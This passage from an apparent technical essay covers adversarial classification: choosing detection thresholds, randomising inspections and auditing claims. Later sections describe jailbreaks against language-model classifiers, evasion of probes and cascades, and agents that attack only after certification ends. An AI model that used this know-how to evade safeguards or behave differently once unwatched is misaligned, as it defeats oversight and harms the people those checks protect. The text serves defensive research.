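With unlimited time, μ is zero and this is the standard cut-off. In the example, any μ between 120 and 200 gives the right decisions. At 150, the cut-offs are 0.75 for card payments, 0.15 for account takeovers and 0.6 for invoices. A single probability cut-off is right only if C, D and k are the same for every input, or if their differences cancel out. In that case, the team can read the list from the most suspicious alert downwards, and the cut-off is wherever it runs out of time.

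### What a limit does once attackers respond

The fraud team's plan leaves card payments and invoices uninspected, so it works only while fraudsters don't notice. If they do, the team has to spread its inspections, as in the earlier games, so that attackers expect the same gain from every input they use.

In the app store game, which follows Dritsoula and colleagues, each false alarm lowers the store's payoff, but the number of false alarms is not limited. Suppose instead that the store's reviewers can handle only a certain number of them. Reviewers also spend time on malicious apps, but the table counts only honest ones because they make up most of the work. The store still holds attackers to the lowest payoff t that its review capacity allows, by detecting each input v for which R(v) exceeds t with probability (R(v) − t)/4.

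| False alarms allowed per 1,000 submissions | Detection probability of inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Attacker's payoff | Store's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 1 | 235 |
| 90 | 0, 0.125, 0.625 | 1.5 | 240 |
| 45 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 245 |
| 22.5 | 0, 0, 0.25 | 3 | 322.5 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 400 |

Cutting the allowance from 13.5 to 4.5 per cent of submissions doubles what each attacker earns but barely changes the store's own loss. Below 4.5 per cent, the loss rises steeply, because each false alarm the store must forgo lets through attacks worth 4.44, compared with 1.11 at higher allowances. A manager who cut the review team by two thirds and saw almost no change in losses might therefore wrongly conclude that the remaining third was useless too.

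The limit also changes the malicious probabilities that the store measures. With an allowance between 45 and 135, attackers use only inputs 2 and 3, and both settle at a malicious probability of 0.217, slightly above the standard cut-off of 0.2. With an allowance below 45, all 100 attackers use input 3, where the malicious probability is 0.526. Under the standard cut-off, the store would flag every submission of that kind, but it doesn't have enough reviewers to do so.

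The fraud team's ranking placed slow inspections lower on the list, but the store can't skip input 3 just because it is slow to review, since attackers would then choose it. The detection probabilities needed to hold attackers to a given payoff don't depend on inspection time, but the number of reviews the store can complete does. If each review of input 3 took twice as long, the reviewers who could handle 45 false alarms would manage only 22.5, and attackers would earn 3 instead of 2.

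How the store should randomise also depends on whether the limit applies on average or every day. The store could flag half the submissions of kind 3 by tossing one coin each morning and flagging either all 90 or none, but reviewers who can handle 45 a day couldn't keep up on days when all 90 are flagged. Tossing a coin for each submission gives the same detection probability and keeps the daily number close to 45.

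### Hard limits on every draw

Lin and colleagues, whose defender places sensors on a network of routes, use the stricter kind of limit. Every set of sensors the defender might draw must stay within a spending budget, the capacity of a server that processes the readings, and a ceiling on the chance of any false alarm.

Their smallest example has one perfect sensor and two routes, each leading to a different target. The attacker earns 3 from an undetected attack and loses 1 from a detected one. The defender loses 1 if the attack is undetected and gains 1 if it is detected. No fixed placement is stable, because the attacker uses the unmonitored route and the defender then wants to move the sensor there. If the attacker can see the sensor, the attacker earns 3 and the defender loses 1.

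Choosing which route to guard by a secret coin toss improves on this. Each route then earns the attacker 1 on average, so the attacker uses both and earns 2, and the defender breaks even. To make a route unprofitable, the defender would have to guard it at least 75 per cent of the time, so deterring attacks on both would take one and a half sensors on average. With only one, the defender can change where attacks happen and how often they succeed, but can't deter them on both routes.

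The calculation is much harder on a realistic network. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best fixed placement of sensors is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case quickly), even if the sensors are perfect and the only limit is their number. In cases small enough to check, their approximate method came within 3.64 per cent of the best placement on average.

### The order of the queue

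Many security teams work through a queue of alerts until the end of the day, so they choose the order in which to check alerts without setting a detection probability for any of them.

Suppose a team receives 100 alerts of type A and 100 of type B every day, nearly all of them false, and can read only 100 of the 200. An attack that triggers type A is worth 4 to the attacker, one that triggers type B is worth 2, and the penalty for detection is 4. If the team always reads type A first, it never reaches type B, and attackers gain 2 from type B attacks. Always reading type B first is worse because attackers then gain 4 from type A attacks.

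The team does best to read type A first on three days out of four, chosen at random, and type B first on the remaining day. Type A then has a detection probability of 0.75 and type B of 0.25, so an attacker earns 1 from either. A queue sorted by malicious probability can't produce this mix, because the two types have the same malicious probability in equilibrium and a small fluctuation would put one of them at the top of the list.

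### Separating the prediction from the decision

The examples so far list every input, but a filter with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion possible inputs. Li and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, criticise earlier learning methods for ignoring operational limits and for always making the same decision about the same input. They use a learned model to estimate what attackers would like to send, and a separate calculation to set how often the defender acts on each input, allowing for evasion and for limits on the defender's resources.

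In *Adversarial AI*, Vorobeychik describes attackers who each have an ideal input and weigh the benefit of evading the filter against the drawback of changing that input. The defender can learn the ideal inputs from malicious examples in past data, assuming attackers sent what they wanted to send. That seems reasonable if no filter was in use when the data was collected. If one was, some of the examples will have been altered to evade it, and the defender will mistake them for what attackers prefer.

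The decision can be written as a linear program. In a simple version, let a(x) be the share of attackers whose ideal input is x, V what an attack is worth if it passes, and c(x, y) the cost of sending y instead of x. The defender chooses detection probabilities π(y) and limits G(x) on what each attacker can earn:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise} \quad & \sum_x a(x)\,G(x) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & G(x) \ge V\,[1-\pi(y)] - c(x,y) \quad \text{for all } x, y, \\ & \sum_y P(y \mid \text{benign})\,\pi(y) \le B, \\ & G(x) \ge 0, \quad 0 \le \pi(y) \le 1. \end{aligned}$$

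B is the share of honest inputs that the defender has the capacity to flag. The learned model provides a(x), and there is no probability cut-off.

In the solution, the probability of flagging a message falls gradually as the message moves away from the spammer's ideal, instead of dropping to zero at a sharp boundary. Suppose V is 1, each changed word lowers the spammer's payoff by 0.2, and the defender wants to limit that payoff to 0.3. The defender then has to flag the ideal message with probability 0.7, and messages one, two and three changes away with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Messages further away can pass. With a sharp boundary three changes away, the spammer would make three changes, get through every time and receive a payoff of 0.4.

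A program with a billion unknowns is too large to solve, so Li and Vorobeychik shrink it in two ways. They describe the decision rule as a weighted sum of parities. A parity is 1 if an input has an even number of the features in some group and −1 if it has an odd number. Any rule on yes-or-no features is a sum of this kind. For example, with χ₁ and χ₂ the parities of two single features and χ₁₂ the parity of the pair, the rule "flag if both features are present" is

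$$\pi = \frac{1 - \chi_1 - \chi_2 + \chi_{12}}{4}.$$

An exact description may need as many parities as there are inputs, but a small selection can approximate it. The program then only has to find the weights of those parities.

They also avoid listing every possible disguise. The program starts with a few, finds the best rule against those, and computes how each attacker would respond. It then adds the new disguises and repeats the process, which is called constraint generation. Vorobeychik notes that an earlier method of this kind, for fixed classifiers, gives an optimal answer when it converges, provided each attacker's response was exact. With the selected parities, the answer is only near-optimal. Li and Vorobeychik report that the approach worked well in extensive experiments.

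In *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, Davis, Dunlavy and colleagues also separate prediction from decision in a project on cyber defence. They aim to hide the defender's posture from adversaries who can observe part of it.

### Different filters for different people

Targets can differ in value even when the inputs look alike. A spear-phishing e-mail is written for a particular person, often with details about their boss or colleagues, and it does more damage if that person can approve payments. In *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015) take a trained e-mail classifier as given and ask how strict the threshold should be for each user.

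Let f be the probability that a malicious e-mail to user u gets past the filter, and FP(f) the false-alarm rate that goes with it on the classifier's ROC curve. L is the expected damage if targeted e-mails reach that user, N the damage from ordinary malicious e-mail, and C the cost of losing legitimate messages. The organisation's loss is

$$\sum_{u \in \text{targets}} f_u L_u + \sum_u \bigl[f_u N_u + FP(f_u)\,C_u\bigr].$$

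The attacker sees the thresholds and targets the users with the highest f × L, but only a few of them, because many similar e-mails would raise an alarm. L includes the chance that the user falls for the e-mail. An organisation can measure this chance by sending harmless test messages.

An example with three users shows why the thresholds should differ. Suppose N is 1 and C is 5 for every user, the attacker targets one user, and the detector is the poor one from an earlier section, whose false-alarm rate is the square of its detection rate.

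| | Damage L | One threshold for all | Strict threshold for the director only | Best personal thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, director | 8 | 37% | 90% | 62% |
| Detection rate, manager | 4 | 37% | 10% | 24% |
| Detection rate, clerk | 2 | 37% | 10% | 10% |
| Attacker's target | | Director | Manager | Director or manager |
| Damage from the attack | | 5.07 | 3.60 | 3.04 |
| Total loss | | 8.98 | 9.65 | 7.34 |

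In the middle column, the director has the threshold that would be best if she were certain to be the target, and the others have the threshold that suits ordinary spam. The attacker then writes to the manager instead, which leaves the organisation worse off than if everyone had the same threshold. The best thresholds leave the attacker indifferent between the director and the manager. The clerk needs no extra protection, because an attack on him earns the attacker only 1.8 even with the lax filter.

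Laszka and colleagues prove that the best defence always gives users the same value of f × L, called Λ, apart from some exceptions at either end. Users whose ordinary threshold already puts them below Λ keep that threshold. If the attacker can choose several targets, some users may stay above Λ, because protecting them further would block too much legitimate mail.

This reduces the calculation to a search for one number, Λ. For a given Λ, the organisation can work out how much each user would add to its losses if targeted, and let the 10 who would add the least be the targets. With 31 users, this avoids comparing over 44 million possible sets of 10 targets.

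None of these thresholds is random, even though the attacker can see them. In the password-guessing example, an attacker could stay just below a known threshold. Here the attacker chooses whom to e-mail but not the score the classifier gives the e-mail, so the outcome is uncertain even when the threshold is known. Randomising between two thresholds for the same user wouldn't help if the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks is convex, as Laszka and colleagues assume, because it would cause at least as many false alarms as a single threshold with the same detection rate.

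They tested the method with naive Bayes filters on two public e-mail collections. The first has 4,601 messages with 57 features each. From the second, the Enron collection, they used 13,500 messages with 500 features each. They generated 31 users with damage values from 0.5 to 5.5, with about half as many users at each higher level, as in a company hierarchy. The personal thresholds gave lower losses than either of two uniform thresholds for every number of targets they tried. The advantage didn't shrink as the number of targets grew, and it was relatively larger on the Enron data.

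One of the two uniform thresholds is set on the assumption that the attacker targets the users with the highest L. An attacker would target them if everyone had the same filter, so this is the best uniform threshold and the comparison is fair. A more demanding test would have included personal thresholds chosen without considering the attacker's response, like those in the middle column of the table. The users and attacks were also simulated, so the results depend on damage values that a real organisation would have to estimate.

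### Auditing claims

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that pays benefits or approves loans based on what applicants choose to claim about themselves, and can check some of the claims at a cost. One example is a US benefit for people with less than 2,000 dollars in countable assets. In earlier audit games, the inspector could adjust both the punishment and the audit rate, but had only one person to audit. Das and colleagues take the punishment as given and allow many applicants with different true circumstances.

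The agency announces an audit probability π for each possible claim. A false claim that pays R earns R − πF on average, where F is the penalty, so the audit probability that limits a liar's average gain to t is again (R − t)/F. The best policy never audits claims below a certain size, and audits larger ones at rates that make all lies worth almost the same.

For example, suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 600 are entitled to 1, 300 to 2 and 100 to 4, and the penalty for a false claim is 4. If the agency audits slightly more than 25 per cent of claims for 2 and slightly more than 75 per cent of claims for 4, a lie earns just under 1. Everyone can get at least 1 by claiming honestly, so nobody lies, and the agency needs about 150 audits. The app store had the same detection probabilities, but its attackers had no honest alternative, so they kept attacking and earned 1 each.

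If the agency stopped auditing claims for 2 and audited half the claims for 4, it would save about 100 audits. But the 600 people entitled to 1 would then claim 2, and the agency would overpay them by 600 in total.

So two thresholds remain. The agency never audits claims below a certain size, and Das and colleagues prove that people entitled to less than some amount lie while people entitled to more tell the truth. Neither threshold is a cut-off on the probability that a claim is false. When the policy works as in the example, that probability is zero for every claim the agency audits.

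The audit rates have to be slightly above the calculated ones, and a rate slightly too low can sharply reduce the agency's payoff. In one of Das and colleagues' examples, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the agency chooses how often to audit claims for 2. At a rate just above 25 per cent, everyone tells the truth and the agency's payoff is about 1.875 per applicant, but just below that rate everyone claims 2 and the payoff drops to about 0.25. At exactly 25 per cent applicants are indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume that they then do whatever is worst for the agency. No rate is exactly optimal, because any rate above 25 per cent could be slightly lower and still keep applicants truthful. An agency unsure of its figures should leave a margin.

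Penalties in real systems often grow with the claim. Das and colleagues mention Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. If the penalty is five times the payment, the audit rate never has to exceed 20 per cent, however large the claim. They also prove that a higher penalty can't hurt the agency. Doubling the penalty did not change the app store's loss, but here the agency collects the penalty. If the penalty doubles, the agency can audit half as often, receive the same amount on average and spend less on audits.

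The calculation is also quick, because the agency has to try only each possible starting point for audits with each claim that liars might make, and the number of these candidates grows with the square of the number of claim sizes. If the mix of applicants is unknown and changes from round to round, the agency can learn which candidate does best, and its average regret shrinks towards zero.

### When false claims use up the audits

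A fixed budget makes the problem harder because the probability of an audit depends on how many people make the same claim. With 45 audits for 90 claims, each claim has a 50 per cent chance of being audited. If the number of claims doubles, the chance falls to 25 per cent, so lying becomes safer as more people do it.

Das and colleagues work out when this can get out of hand. If the budget is at most

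$$n \cdot \frac{R_{\text{top}} - R_{\text{next}}}{F_{\text{top}}}$$

audits for n applicants, where the two R's are the highest and second-highest payments, then everyone claiming the highest payment is an equilibrium whatever the agency's policy. With the 1,000 applicants above, that limit is 500, although about 150 audits are enough when everyone is truthful. Suppose the agency has 400. If everyone claims 4, each faces a 40 per cent chance of an audit and a liar expects 2.4, which is more than any of them could get by telling the truth.

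With more than 500 audits, the agency can rule this out. It announces that if more people than expected claim the highest payment, it will use all its audits on those claims. Even if all 1,000 people claimed 4, each would then have a more than 50 per cent chance of being audited, and a person entitled to 2 would do better to claim 2. In the truthful equilibrium the agency carries out only its usual 150 audits, but it needs more than 350 others in reserve for the threat to work.

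This may be too pessimistic for applicants who can't coordinate, since Das and colleagues assume the worst equilibrium. But a single attacker who can easily raise alarms doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. In the queue example, 100 harmless decoys of type A every day would halve the share of type A alerts that the team could read on the days when it started with them. The detection probability would fall from 0.75 to 0.375, and the attacker would earn 2.5 instead of 1 from a real attack of type A. The decoys are worth sending only if they take little effort and the team doesn't penalise the sender when it reads one.

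## When the model's score is not the true probability

The decoys in the fraud team's queue raise false alarms, but attackers more often want their attacks to go undetected. Most of the rules so far make that difficult because they assume that the defender knows the malicious probability q, or at least what each input is worth to an attacker. A real filter has only a score from a model trained on labelled past inputs.

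A score is calibrated if, for example, 20 per cent of the inputs with a score of 0.2 are malicious. Even a perfectly calibrated score reflects the base rate and the attacks of the period that the training data came from.

After the model is trained, attacks may become more or less common, attackers may switch to other inputs, or they may disguise an attack so that it scores low but does the same harm. Correcting the old scores can account only for the first change, and it requires the new base rate, which can't be estimated from old data.

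### When attacks become more or less common

Suppose the base rate changes from p₀ to p₁ and everything else stays the same. By Elkan's correction, the new score s₁ satisfies

$$\frac{s_1}{1-s_1} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

Developers often need this correction because they train on a much higher proportion of attacks than the filter will receive in use. If a model is trained on equal numbers of attacks and honest inputs, then used where 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data but 9 to 99 in use, a probability of 8.3 per cent. Instead of correcting the scores, the defender can move the threshold. In this example, a cut-off of 0.2 on the true probability becomes a threshold of 0.961 on the raw score.

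The correction multiplies every input's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the order of the inputs. Only the assumption that the defender knows p has failed, and the threshold results hold again once the defender uses the corrected value.

The new base rate can be difficult to estimate. Suppose a filter catches 80 per cent of attacks and flags 5 per cent of honest inputs, and it now flags 6.5 per cent of all inputs. The base rate should be (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 2 per cent. But if attackers have learned to evade the filter and it now catches only 20 per cent of them, the same flag rate implies a base rate of 10 per cent. The defender would underestimate the number of attacks by a factor of five and correct every score in the wrong direction.

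### When attackers switch inputs

In the app store, a model trained while every attacker submitted input 3 gives that input a score of 0.526 and the others zero. If half the attackers leave, the correction lowers the score to 0.357, which is the true probability. If all the attackers move to input 2 instead, the true probabilities are 0.270 for input 2 and zero for input 3. The score still ranks input 3 first, and no correction that preserves the order of the scores can fix the ranking.

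Recalibration usually fits a rising curve that converts scores into attack frequencies in labelled data, so it also preserves the order of the scores. Recalibrating on old data would reveal no error here, because the score was correct for the old attackers.

The standard cut-off and the Neyman–Pearson argument for a threshold on the likelihood ratio both assume that P(x | attack) stays fixed, and this assumption fails. The thresholds on attack gain that Dritsoula and colleagues derived do not depend on it.

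### When attackers disguise an input

Thresholds on attack gain fail if the defender can't tell how much an attacker gains from an input. Suppose attackers learn to disguise an app that earns them 4 as an app of kind 1. The store's equilibrium rule never flags kind 1, because those apps used to earn attackers only 1. Every attacker now earns 4, and the store still flags 135 honest apps of kinds 2 and 3. Its loss is 535 per 1,000 submissions, compared with 400 if it had no filter.

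In the theory, the disguised app is another input with a gain of 4, and the store should flag it as often as any other app with that gain. But the store can't tell it apart from an honest app of kind 1. If attackers could freely disguise an app as any kind, the store would do best to flag no apps.

A model has to extrapolate to inputs unlike those in its training data, and attackers can search for inputs on which it extrapolates badly. They can learn a lot about which inputs these are from the filter's past decisions. Recalibrating the model on old data can't correct its scores for a new disguise, because those data contain no examples of it.

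### Training on simulated attacks

One remedy is to add disguised attacks to the training data. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) turned this into a general method in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. The defender trains a classifier, works out how the sender of each malicious example would alter it to get past that classifier, adds the altered examples to the data and retrains, repeating the process until it produces no new alterations.

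At that point, the training data contain every simulated attacker's best disguise against the final classifier. The training loss includes the loss on those disguises, plus the losses on the originals and on earlier disguises, and none of these losses can be negative. So the loss to attackers who respond to the classifier can't exceed the final training loss, which the learning algorithm tries to minimise.

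This bound applies to the training examples and holds only if the simulated attackers respond as well as real ones would. It also fails if the defender removes or reweights the added examples. Since the best disguise is often too hard to compute, Li and colleagues search for it by changing one feature at a time from several random starting points. They prove a weaker bound that allows for the chance that this search misses it.

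In their experiments, the process usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. On Enron e-mails with 30 features, it did nearly as well as an earlier method that minimised the loss directly but couldn't handle many more features. It also made several kinds of classifier more robust on e-mails with 2,000 features and on images of handwritten digits. The test attacks were also simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against attackers who do something the simulation leaves out.

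The method needs a formula for how hard it is to change one input into another, and nobody has a convincing one for requests written in ordinary language. Developers of language models now use other language models to write the attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from written rules that describe permitted and forbidden content. The rules might permit explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers to match the rules. The researchers translate and paraphrase these, combine them with known ways of getting past safeguards, and have a model invent further attacks. They also add a large amount of harmless text to limit false alarms.

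The defender can cover a new threat by rewriting the rules. Unlike the earlier method, rewriting has no natural stopping point and no bound on the loss, so the defender has to test it to know whether it works.

### How developers choose a threshold

The resulting classifiers screen what people ask a language model and what it answers. They are meant to stop it from helping someone make a chemical weapon, for example. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a subject, so it is much more useful to an attacker than one that works once.

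Developers don't usually derive the threshold from how much harm each of the two errors does. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic set thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1 per cent of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied detectors that flag requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on flagging ordinary prompts and 5 on missing attacks. Flagging harmless security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of 2, but the data used to set the threshold didn't include such questions. On the ROC curve, this means loosening the threshold as long as one more percentage point of false alarms adds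 more than ten points of detection.

That slope equals (1 − p)/p × C/D, so how bad the weights imply a missed attack is, relative to a false alarm, depends on the base rate p. If 1 per cent of prompts are attacks, a slope of 10 means that a missed attack counts as about ten times as bad as a false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the same slope means that it counts as about a thousand times as bad.

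Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but too many got through. The table shows both weightings for their preferred detector, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations the language model already computes. The last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Error rate | Probe, weight 1 on misses | Probe, weight 5 on misses | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
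|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 10.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 69.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A threshold that works on one kind of input can fail on another. A simpler probe than the one in the table averaged its readings over the whole prompt. It missed 14 per cent of short attacks but 99 per cent of attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The probe in the table averages over short stretches of the prompt and uses the highest average. It missed only 3 per cent of the long attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts.

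### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses attacks that someone wrote or recorded beforehand. On one such test, the filter built by Sharma and colleagues raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14 per cent to over 95 per cent. It also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. A probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 recorded attempts let through about 1.4 per cent. These figures don't include attackers' responses to the defence, and neither does Dalvi and colleagues' count of 93 missed spams, which came before the spammers responded to the corrected filter.

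Developers also pay people to attack a filter, and these attackers change their methods as they learn. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attacks, nobody obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But that version refused many more harmless requests than later ones did, and the 95 per cent figure comes from a later version.

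Attackers later got past filters of this type by disguising requests and answers so that neither looked harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues responded with classifiers that read the request and answer together. In their results table, a failure is serious if one attack obtains reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Attempts | Serious failures | Live traffic refused |
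|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The newest system has the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on a single failure. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time (treating attempts as independent). The evidence for the fall in cost is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in robustness. A paid programme can also miss attacks. Nobody in the programme found a fully effective universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside it did, with considerable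 effort and automated tools.

Most of the improvement in refusal rates came before the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported, but when Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design themselves, its rate was only 0.073 per cent.

Kramár and colleagues are more pessimistic about attackers who adapt, and state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks. When a language model rewrote forbidden requests to look innocent, the preferred probe missed 42 per cent of them. Giving the attacking model feedback over several rounds worked no better than letting it repeat its first attempt. But their best attack prompt succeeded 26 per cent of the time, and at that rate there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed. The true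 figure would be lower, because some requests are much harder to disguise than others.

Repetition is also why they think random rules may be undesirable here, since an attacker whose prompt is refused may lose only the time it takes to send another.

### A cheap filter before a costly one

Checking every exchange with a second language model takes a lot of compute, so both companies use a filter that needs less compute to decide which exchanges need a closer look. Many false alarms from the filter are acceptable, because each one leads to another check instead of a refusal.

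Cunningham and colleagues first used a small classifier that sent about 10 per cent of traffic to one three times its size. The small classifier had to process all the traffic, so it accounted for 77 per cent of the compute. Replacing it with a probe cut the compute for the first check to almost nothing. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system based its final decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they are less likely to both misclassify the same input.

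Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score, much like those in a sequential test. The system passes prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8 per cent of prompts gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

An attack that scores low enough on the probe never reaches the second classifier. If the probe sends on 90 per cent of attacks and the second classifier catches 99 per cent of those, the system catches about 89 per cent. Improving the second classifier can't raise that above 90 per cent, so attackers who adapt have a reason to concentrate on evading the probe.

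### The quantities nobody has measured

A developer would need to know the attack gain, the base rate and the detection penalty to apply the earlier threshold rules to language models, but none of the three has been measured yet.

Developers publish the share of queries they refuse, which includes both false alarms and attacks caught. Suppose a filter refuses 0.05 per cent of queries and catches 95 per cent of attacks. If one query in 10,000 is an attack, 19 per cent of refusals are justified, but if one in 100,000 is, only about 2 per cent are.

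The detection penalty depends on what happens after a refusal and on how easily an attacker can replace a lost account.

Tests measure how much detail an attacker obtains, not what the detail is worth. Cunningham and colleagues did measure one part of the attack gain, the loss of quality that comes with a disguise. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32 and 49 per cent under two disguises that had worked against older filters. So disguise can make an attack less valuable, but the loss varies, and attackers will look for disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

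### A separate threshold for each type of attack

*Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) simulates the customers of an imaginary AI company because data on labelled attacks is lacking. Lee points out that real companies have good reasons not to publish such data, since the labels would show how many attacks got through and what the detectors look for.

The simulation produces sessions from honest users and from eight types of attacker. Some try to jailbreak the model, some flood the service with requests, and some collect answers to train a rival model (distillation). Lee trained a standard machine-learning classifier on labels like those a company would have, with delays, missed attacks and false accusations against honest users. In the test data, 3.22 per cent of sessions were truly malicious, but only 1.47 per cent were labelled malicious. Using the second figure in the base-rate correction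 would make the estimated odds of an attack too low by a factor of 2.2 on every input.

The imperfect labels also made the classifier look much worse than it was. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 99 per cent of the true attacks, but only 38 per cent of the sessions the company had labelled malicious.

Lee then compared ways of naming the type of attack. Choosing the most probable label almost never identified jailbreaking or distillation, even though the classifier ranked those sessions well, because nearly all sessions are benign and "benign" usually had the highest probability in close cases. The best alternative labels a session benign if the classifier gives that label a probability of at least 95 per cent. Otherwise, it chooses the attack type whose probability is highest relative to that type's threshold.

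Lee measured each rule with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks found with the share of flags that are correct. The new rule raised the score from 0.01 to 0.83 for jailbreaking and from 0 to 0.65 for distillation, but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.51 for flooding. It still barely detected agentic misuse (using the model's tools to attack), with a score of 0.04.

These results fit the standard theory, in which attack types should have different cut-offs if missing them does different amounts of harm. But Lee tuned the thresholds on the imperfect labels and didn't derive them from the harm that errors cause. Lee also assumed the attack rates, and the classifier may only have learned patterns that were built into the simulation. The simulated attackers respond to suspensions and rate limits, but not to the classifier or its thresholds. The study therefore supports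 separate thresholds as a way to handle rare attack types, but doesn't test what happens once attackers adapt to them.

### Good behaviour until the certificate arrives

An attacker can also wait until nobody is checking. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) studies an evaluator who tests a robot or software agent, certifies it if harmful events are rare enough, and then stops inspecting. The attacker can interfere with the system throughout and can see when the evaluator issues the certificate. Singh assumes that the evaluator can't revoke the certificate and that an inactive attacker leaves no trace.

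The attacker's plan is to do nothing until certification and then attack. Up to that point, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so any test certifies both equally often. Let v be the chance of a harmful event in each trial under attack and u the chance without one. If the evaluator certifies unattacked systems with probability at least 1 − γ and then allows H uninspected trials, the expected number of extra harmful events is at least

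$$H\,(v-u)\,(1-\gamma).$$

With 1,000 trials, v = 0.5, u = 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of certification, the attacker causes at least 380 extra events. A stricter test doesn't reduce this number unless it also certifies fewer unattacked systems. In the app store's terms, trials after certification have a detection probability of zero, so attackers target those trials.

Singh also simulated two robots working together. An attack that began after certification led to unsafe commands in 34 of 36 later episodes, but the evaluator was very lenient and issued the certificate after only three clean trials. A second experiment used a software agent doing banking tasks. Starting from the same test histories, the agent committed 96 security violations in 192 tasks with the attack on and none in 191 with it off.

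The attacker may not need to see the certificate. Singh gave a language model an adversarial goal and, before each task, a noisy clue about whether testing had ended. The model caused an average of 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the clues were random. But some runs had missing outcomes, and the difference could be zero under the least favourable assumption about them.

Continued monitoring removes the safe period. Singh tested a monitor that keeps a running likelihood-ratio test and permanently stops the agent if violations become too frequent. Even when the attacker knew the rule and could see the test's current value, violations fell from 12 to 3.81 per 24 tasks. There were no false alarms in the 48 runs without an attack.

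Much of that reduction came from stopping work. The monitored agents completed an average of 12.2 of their 24 tasks. At the unmonitored rate of one violation every two tasks, doing fewer tasks would by itself have cut violations to about 6.1. The monitor also depends on trustworthy records of what the agent did, and it can't undo harm that occurs before it raises an alarm.
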